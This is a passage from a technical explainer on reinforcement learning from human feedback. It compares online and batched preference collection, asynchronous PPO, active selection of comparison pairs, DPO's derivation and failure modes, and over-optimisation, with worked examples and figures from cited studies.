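$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of labels collected before PPO starts and $N$ is the total by the end. For example, with 10,000 initial labels and 60,000 in total, the quota is 31,875 a quarter of the way through training and 47,500 halfway through, so most of the labelling happens early. Setting $N_0$ equal to $N$ gives offline collection.

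PPO paused whenever the labels fell behind the quota. To avoid this, the system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting with the labellers. It trained the reward model once before PPO started and 19 more times during the run, at equal steps in the quota. The quota grew faster early on, so about half of the retrainings came in the first 30% of the run. For each retraining, the reward model started again from the original language model and made one pass through every label collected so far.

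For some questions, labellers chose among two responses from the current policy and two from the original model. The team used these choices to measure how often labellers preferred the current policy's responses, then added the choices to the training data.

### What the online system gained

Online collection made little or no difference for continuing stories in a given style. With 5,000 comparisons each, the online and offline models won equally often when the goal was a happy continuation, and the online model won 52% of the time when the goal was vivid description. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that this might be because these tasks need very little data.

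In summarisation, by contrast, labellers preferred the online model to the offline model when each was trained on 60,000 labels. They chose the online model's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its table of results. For news articles, the figure in the table is 65%. The researchers also found that the offline model's summaries of Reddit posts were often inaccurate.

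These figures come from single training runs, which can vary. In the same table, the online model with 60,000 labels beat an online model with 30,000 only 40% of the time on Reddit posts. Extra labels are unlikely to have made the summaries worse, so chance can probably produce a 60–40 split between two runs, and 64–36 is only slightly larger. Ziegler and colleagues also said that the online model's three-point lead on news articles in ROUGE, the word-overlap measure, could be largely noise.

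The comparison may also be biased toward online collection. The team had expected to need online labels, so it required fast answers from labellers even in the offline experiments. If it had planned to collect labels offline, it could have spent more time checking them.

### Why the team recommended batches

Despite these results, Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect comparisons in batches in future, for three reasons. The online software was complicated because labelling, reward modelling and PPO ran together, and a bug in any of them broke the whole run. The machine learning was hard to debug because nobody could easily work on one part at a time, and the researchers often had to switch to offline training to find a fault. Bad labels were also difficult to catch in time.

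With batched collection, each stage runs separately, and a round of labelling can take as long as needed to check the labels carefully. Ziegler and colleagues also cited an earlier dialogue study in which online and batched training performed about equally well in simulation.

Stiennon and colleagues switched to batches the next year. They trained four generations of reward models, on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons, and had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from. By the counts in their appendix, fewer than a quarter of the final comparisons included a summary from a policy trained with PPO. The rest used only summaries written by humans, samples from supervised models, and the best of several samples from a supervised model. Their summaries were much better than those of 2019, but they had also changed the models and trained their labellers more closely,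 so the improvement can't all be attributed to batching.

### Anthropic's weekly loop

Bai and colleagues wanted more comparisons of good replies, because their reward models became less reliable at high scores. They collected three tranches of data, each from stronger models than the last:

| Tranche | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
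|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model trained to act as if it had been shown examples of good conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, with a reward model picking the best of usually 16 samples | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Iterated "online" | Policies trained with reinforcement learning, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | None | 67% |

In each round of the last tranche, the team used its best policies to collect comparisons, mixed these with the existing data, and trained new reward models and then new policies.

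Good replies are harder to tell apart, so the fall in accuracy from 74% to 67% doesn't mean the new data was bad. Bai and colleagues took the decline as a sign that the loop was producing better replies. The last tranche also contributed the fewest helpfulness comparisons, which may have lowered accuracy on it a little.

Reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied, which is a problem for a loop that depends on comparing them. If a trained policy gives C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each, two samples from it are the same answer 82% of the time, and comparing an answer with itself gives no information about preferences. If one sample comes from the untrained policy instead, the two match only 14% of the time. Bai and colleagues addressed this by deploying several snapshots of the policy at once, from different points in training and different rounds of the loop. This also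 let them compare the snapshots with each other.

Workers clearly preferred the policies from this loop to those trained on the first two tranches alone. But the newer policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled test that kept all other settings the same. It trained one policy using the roughly 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in the base tranche, and another using the same number of comparisons, about 15,000 from each tranche. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

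This is good evidence that comparisons of better replies are more useful than the same number of comparisons of weaker ones. It is less clear how much the weekly loop added, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which needs no reinforcement learning. Training a policy on only the first two tranches, with the same total number of comparisons, would have helped to separate the two effects. The later tranches may also have had better labels, since Bai and colleagues thought the workers' quality had probably improved during the project.

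The loop only partly solved the problem. Workers' preferences between successive snapshots still didn't match the reward models' predictions, and the researchers attributed a significant part of the mismatch to the policy's replies moving away from the training data.

### Weekly batches for Llama 2

For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. Labellers wrote a prompt and chose between two responses, which came from different versions of the model and were sampled with different amounts of randomness to increase variety. Meta trained five successive chat models this way. Before each new round of tuning, it gathered comparisons of the latest model's responses, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on responses unlike those it was trained on.

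Meta's experience also shows a risk of relying only on the newest data. Meta trained its early chat models to imitate the highest-scoring of several sampled responses, and added PPO only after the fourth version. The third version imitated samples from the second version alone and got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poetry. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions and said this fixed the problem, but gave no figures. Stiennon and colleagues and Bai and colleagues had also kept their old comparisons when they added new ones.

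### Asynchronous training

Even with a fixed reward model, the policy can learn from out-of-date responses. In *synchronous* training, the policy generates a batch of responses, learns from them, and only then generates the next batch. This leaves expensive hardware idle, and Lambert notes that one very long answer can hold up a whole batch. In *asynchronous* training, some GPUs keep generating responses while others update the policy, so the updates use responses from a slightly older version of the policy.

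Noukhovitch and colleagues measured the effect of this delay on the Reddit summarisation task. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model as the standard of quality and a smaller one for the rewards. They had the policy generate between 1 and 64 small batches at a time and updated it once on each, so later updates used older samples. PPO performed about equally well with one batch and two, but got much worse as the number grew. Older samples seemed mainly to slow PPO down, since quality at a given KL divergence stayed about the same.

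Online DPO (explained in the next section) tolerated old samples better than the other methods. It samples two responses, uses the reward model to pick the better one, and trains the policy directly on that comparison. Larger policies also tolerated old samples better, but larger reward models didn't help.

With a delay of only one step, asynchronous online DPO performed almost as well as synchronous training. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot both ways, and GPT-4o preferred each version's answers to human-written ones 57.2% of the time. Asynchronous training took 38% less time. On school mathematics problems, it reduced the time by 41%, from 218 to 129 minutes, with no loss of accuracy. The two savings are nearly the same, although the paper suggests that the approach may suit reasoning even better. It calls the mathematics result "68% faster", but that figure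 measures the increase in speed rather than the time saved.

Longer delays make the samples less informative. Developers can correct for old samples by weighting each one by PPO's probability ratio. Suppose the three answers had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when the policy wrote them, and now have 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Each C then counts six times and each A only a sixth. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 100 of these old samples are worth about 26 new ones:

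$$\frac{100}{\dfrac{0.1^2}{0.6} + \dfrac{0.3^2}{0.3} + \dfrac{0.6^2}{0.1}} \approx 26$$

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a falling effective sample size reliably predicted noisier updates. Their method takes smaller steps when the effective sample size drops, and also changes the baseline. It kept training stable even with samples 128 steps old.

Stability depends on the size of each step as well as the delay. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied how often the model writing the responses received the latest weights. The largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between these refreshes, so refreshing half as often roughly halved it.

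Above that limit, the time before training collapsed was also roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. Halving the rate could therefore just double that time, and a long period of rising rewards didn't prove that training was stable. Both studies used tasks with checkable answers, and Song and colleagues used GRPO, so the exact limits may not apply to PPO with a learned reward model.

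### How much new labels add

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest recent gain from collecting labels during training. Its method updates both the reward model and the policy as new choices between responses arrive. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline training on 200,000.

That is a much bigger gain than anything in the 2019 experiments, but the two methods differ in more than timing. The new one also estimated the reward model's uncertainty, used it to choose which responses to compare, and added a small positive "nudge" to each training signal. The tenfold saving is the combined effect of all these differences.

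Asghari and colleagues also expect that a million labels would match a billion collected offline. This extrapolation assumes that the advantage keeps growing, since the prediction involves 50 times as many of their own labels as the measured result and 5,000 times as many offline labels.

### Choosing which pairs to label

A team that collects labels in batches can use each batch to decide what to ask next, which is called *active learning*. Ziegler and colleagues saw this as another advantage of batches. The labels train only the reward model, by ordinary supervised learning, so existing methods for choosing examples in batches apply directly.

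A natural choice is to ask about pairs that the reward model scores almost equally, because these comparisons provide the most information about Bradley–Terry scores. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) takes this approach and proves a guarantee on the number of labels it needs. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead gives the policy a bonus for exploring areas that past comparisons cover poorly. In the running example, that would mean sampling C more often at the start, before its score is well known.

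Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, got better results by looking for pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 open models and used an ensemble of small reward networks to estimate each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule picked two responses, and a language model judged them. The team used these comparisons to train one model directly, with DPO, and to train a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in points out of 100. The first column of results averages four tests of the DPO model, and the second is for the reward model on RewardBench 2.

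| How the rule picks two responses | Model trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain result | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two responses that are probably good | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| One probably good, one probably bad | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +12.0 | +33.9 |

Standard methods for choosing which responses to compare did worse than random choice in several cases. A rule designed to find the best response tends to pair two strong ones, and Melikidze and colleagues argue that such pairs give a noisier training signal than pairs with a clear gap in quality.

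The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. The argument for near-ties is that they give more precise estimates of the scores when the Bradley–Terry model holds. In this experiment, choosing the most uncertain pairs didn't hurt the reward model, which did better than with randomly chosen pairs by a margin just within the noise. The same choice hurt the model trained directly on the comparisons much more.

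The savings also depended on what the labels were for. Models trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs beat those trained on 60,000 random ones, which is the basis for the paper's claim to need only a sixth of the data. Reward models needed about 40,000 well-chosen pairs to match training on the full set without active selection, so the saving is closer to a third for the pipeline described here, which needs a reward model. A language model supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how tired or careless human labelers would affect the choice between near-ties and clear gaps.

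The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues describes methods that choose the annotator as well as the pair, using a reliability number for each person. Typically, this number multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the true gap is 1, a person with a reliability of 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and a person with a reliability of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. If the developer knows these numbers, one answer from the first person provides about seven times as much information about the gap as one from the second. Liu and colleagues warn that many active learning methods rely on simplified approximations of the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how good these are for deep networks.

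### A fixed reward model in place of people

A developer can also keep collecting new comparisons without human labelers by using a fixed reward model to compare the policy's latest responses. Noukhovitch and colleagues did this throughout their experiments. Newer responses still helped, even though the reward model never changed, because the policy was learning from answers it was currently likely to give.

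But this doesn't update the reward model. Take the overrated answer C from the section on over-optimisation, which has a true value of 0.5, compared with 1 for B. People who judged by true value would choose B over C 62% of the time, so retraining on a new batch of human comparisons would lower C's score. The fixed reward model would pick C every time, and a thousand more of its labels would only push the policy further towards C.

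## Training on comparisons without a separate reward model

A policy can learn from comparisons without a reward model to score its answers. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

DPO is usually called an offline method, meaning that the policy trains on a fixed set of responses instead of sampling its own. The term applies no matter how recently labellers made the comparisons.

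### Turning the policy into a reward model

The derivation starts from the best policy under the KL penalty, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z$. Solving that formula for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real model, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z$ cancels:

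$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

We can check this on the three answers about the blue sky, with β = 1:

| Answer | Score | Reference probability | Best policy's probability | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
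| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 1.23 |

The log-ratios of B and A differ by exactly 1, the gap in their scores. The two sets of probabilities are therefore enough to calculate that people choose B over A 73% of the time.

DPO runs this backwards. It puts the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts it until its log-ratios predict the labellers' choices. The loss for one comparison is

$$L = -\ln\sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

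This is the ordinary reward-model loss, with β times the log-ratio as the score. If we minimize it on the 300 comparisons from the section on Bradley–Terry, the policy almost exactly matches the probabilities in the table, without reinforcement learning. A smaller β makes the policy move further. With β = 0.5, the log-ratios of B and A have to differ by 2 to give the same preference.

Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. As in reward-model training, the comparisons that the current log-ratios predict worst get the most weight. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

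DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, where PPO needs four networks. It also avoids generating text during training, which is slow.

### The first results

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on film reviews, using a classifier's rating of how positive the text was as the true reward. At every KL divergence they measured, DPO got a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The two methods have the same optimum, so PPO must have fallen short of it, as it did in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments.

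On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO beat them 26% of the time.

PPO's 57% looks low compared with the nearly 80% that Huang and colleagues later reported for PPO on the Reddit task, though they used a different judge. The 2023 results show that DPO works and is easy to run, but they are weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned PPO.

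### Where the equivalence breaks down

On paper, DPO and the two-stage pipeline arrive at the same policy. That depends on several assumptions.

One assumption is that the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences. If it doesn't, neither DPO nor training with a separate reward model can be relied on to find the policy people would like best, but this alone doesn't make their results differ. When preferences form a cycle, both methods fit the same misleading scores to the same comparisons.

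The assumption that the comparisons cover all the relevant responses matters more. Suppose labellers compare only A and B, and B wins 73% of the time. DPO's loss depends only on the policy's odds between A and B. A policy that gives A, B and C 38%, 52% and 10% of the time has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that gives C 98% of the time and splits the rest between A and B in the same proportion. With β = 1, the second policy would be optimal for PPO only if the reward model scored C at about 6.5, because PPO samples C and applies the KL penalty to it.

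In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO's loss can have infinitely many minima of this kind. When they trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions, DPO and two related methods all moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent any set of probabilities. Real networks can't, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example that fits our three answers. Suppose A, B and C start out equally likely, and the network has a single parameter that multiplies B's weight by some factor and divides C's by the same factor. If nearly all the comparisons are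 between A and B, DPO raises B's probability to fit them, which lowers the probability of C, the best answer. With β = 10, the average score falls from 1.00 to 0.97, even with unlimited comparisons that follow Bradley–Terry perfectly. Reinforcement learning on the true scores would move the parameter in the opposite direction and raise the average to 1.02.

A language model is much more flexible than this, and a real reward model wouldn't have the true scores. Still, Gopalan and colleagues report that a version of DPO with extra variables to correct the problem matched held-out human preferences better than standard DPO.

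The equivalence between DPO and RLHF concerns the exact optimum, and training may move toward a different policy. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods have different optima when a condition it identifies fails. In the proof, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between a preferred and a rejected response widens beyond the gap under RLHF's best policy.

DPO can also widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. This often happens and isn't always a fault. The reference model was usually trained on the preferred responses, so almost any movement away from it makes them less likely. In 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, summaries at first improved as this happened. The danger is that the freed probability goes to responses nobody has compared.

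### PPO and DPO on the same data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran one of the broader studies comparing the two methods. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter chat model with DPO and with PPO on five datasets, using the same labelled comparisons for both, and averaged the results of 11 benchmarks across six categories. The starting model averaged 56.8.

| Training data | DPO | PPO |
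|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena votes (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's assistant data | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (AI labels) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (AI labels) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO won every time, by an average of 0.7 points. Its lead was largest in coding, at 2.9 points, but DPO was 2.5 points ahead on truthfulness. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety came almost entirely from the Arena data, and on three of the other four datasets it did slightly worse than DPO.

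The choice of data affected results far more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. A team with a limited budget would probably gain more from better comparison data than from switching to PPO.

A separate reward model can also score answers to prompts nobody has labelled. Ivison and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model and practice questions from a school mathematics benchmark to raise accuracy on that benchmark from 46% to 62%. But adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general training mix brought no overall improvement.

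### Changing only the source of the responses

PPO and DPO differ both in their loss and in whether the policy generates samples during training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared offline and online training using the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO that trains the gap between two responses towards a fixed target. The offline version learned from a fixed dataset. The online version sampled pairs of responses from the current policy, and a preference model trained on that same dataset chose the better response in each pair. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger model provided judgements in place of people.

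The online policies reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version.

They then tested possible reasons for the gap. In the most revealing test, they trained an offline policy on every pair from an online run. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. Training on them in shuffled order removed little of the gap on three of the four datasets, though a little shuffling did no harm. Having the right responses somewhere in the data therefore wasn't enough.

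The running example suggests why order matters. Suppose a policy already gives C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each. Learning to prefer B to A by two to one then moves only a third of a percentage point of probability from A to B. Learning the same preference at the start, when A and B made up 90% of the answers, would have had a large effect.

Training on better responses didn't close the gap either. Pairs from the final online policy were much better than the original data, but offline training on them barely improved on the starting policy. Offline training helped more when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. The gap narrowed slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

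Accuracy at picking the preferred response in a pair was a poor guide to how well a policy wrote. The offline policies learned to classify 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs correctly. The online policies stayed at about 50% or below but wrote better responses, as judged by an AI model. All of these policies were small models by current standards.

### Why sampling helps if it adds no information

This result is puzzling, because all of the reward model's information about what people prefer comes from the same comparisons, and sampling from the policy can't add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under idealised conditions the two routes give the same policy, provided the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scores.

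They then measured the gap on Reddit summaries, using DPO for both online and offline training. For online training, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, had a reward model rank them, and trained on the best and the worst. The online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same as they varied the amount of data. A policy already trained with offline DPO also improved after further training on its own samples, with no new human labels.

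Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule for good summaries from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that score well under that rule. DPO, by contrast, has to learn to write from the same limited data. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

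The explanation also predicts that the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The advantage fell to about one point for two-word summaries, and it disappeared when the researchers scored summaries by overlap with a reference text, since a judge then needs to know the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it.

Those are good tests, but another result from Swamy and colleagues suggests a second cause. When the offline pairs came from the starting policy, the first round of online training did no better than offline DPO. Some of online training's advantage in the other experiments may therefore come from comparing the policy's own summaries instead of other models', which would fit the findings of Tang and colleagues. This can't be the full explanation, because a round that started from the offline-trained policy still helped. Swamy and colleagues say only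 that they found the least evidence against their own hypothesis.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. In a 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained summarisation models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method that stops widening the gap between two responses once it is large enough. They tried seven values of β and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

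With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. When the penalty was weak, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest models deteriorated soonest, and IPO was affected least. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, though a simple quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about equally well.

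A developer can't easily tell when to stop training, because within each model size, neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at picking the preferred response predicted how good its summaries were. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but didn't stop the decline.

DPO's derivation requires a fixed β and a fixed reference model, but adjusting β during training may help. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that adjusts β separately for each preference pair. The method beat ordinary DPO and most of its variants on chatbot benchmarks.

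### Iterated and online DPO

Direct methods can also use fresh samples. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop that starts with existing comparisons. In each round, the developer trains on all the data so far, samples two new responses to each prompt in a batch, has a judge choose between them, and adds the results to the data. Human judges would be ideal, but Dong and colleagues couldn't afford them, so they used a preference model trained on public datasets.

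As with batched collection, each new round provides more evidence about the answers that the policy has begun to favour.

The choice of reference model affects how far the policy can move from its starting point. Swamy and colleagues used the policy that generated each round's samples as the reference for that round. With this choice, two rounds with β = 1 and the same scores would have the same target policy as one round with β = 0.5, which gives C 66% of the time instead of 34%. Some of the gain from an extra round may therefore come from a weaker overall penalty.

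Online DPO, which Noukhovitch and colleagues used in their asynchronous training, shortens each round to a single batch. Unlike the original DPO, it uses a reward model and samples responses during training, but it still needs no value model.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterated DPO consistently beat offline DPO, but generating and judging new responses in every round is expensive. Iterated DPO therefore loses much of the saving that made DPO attractive.

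### What developers use

In March 2025, Swamy and colleagues wrote that the most capable models almost always learn from preferences in two stages, first training a reward model and then using it for online reinforcement learning. The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues also treats this two-stage pipeline as the standard framework and DPO as the leading one-stage alternative.

Among open recipes from 2025 and 2026, OLMo 3 used a direct method, and Nemotron 3 Super used a reward model and reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues explain that direct methods appeal to teams with limited resources because they are easier to tune than PPO and need less memory. These advantages matter less to a developer who already runs reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and so already has the software for sampling and scoring responses.
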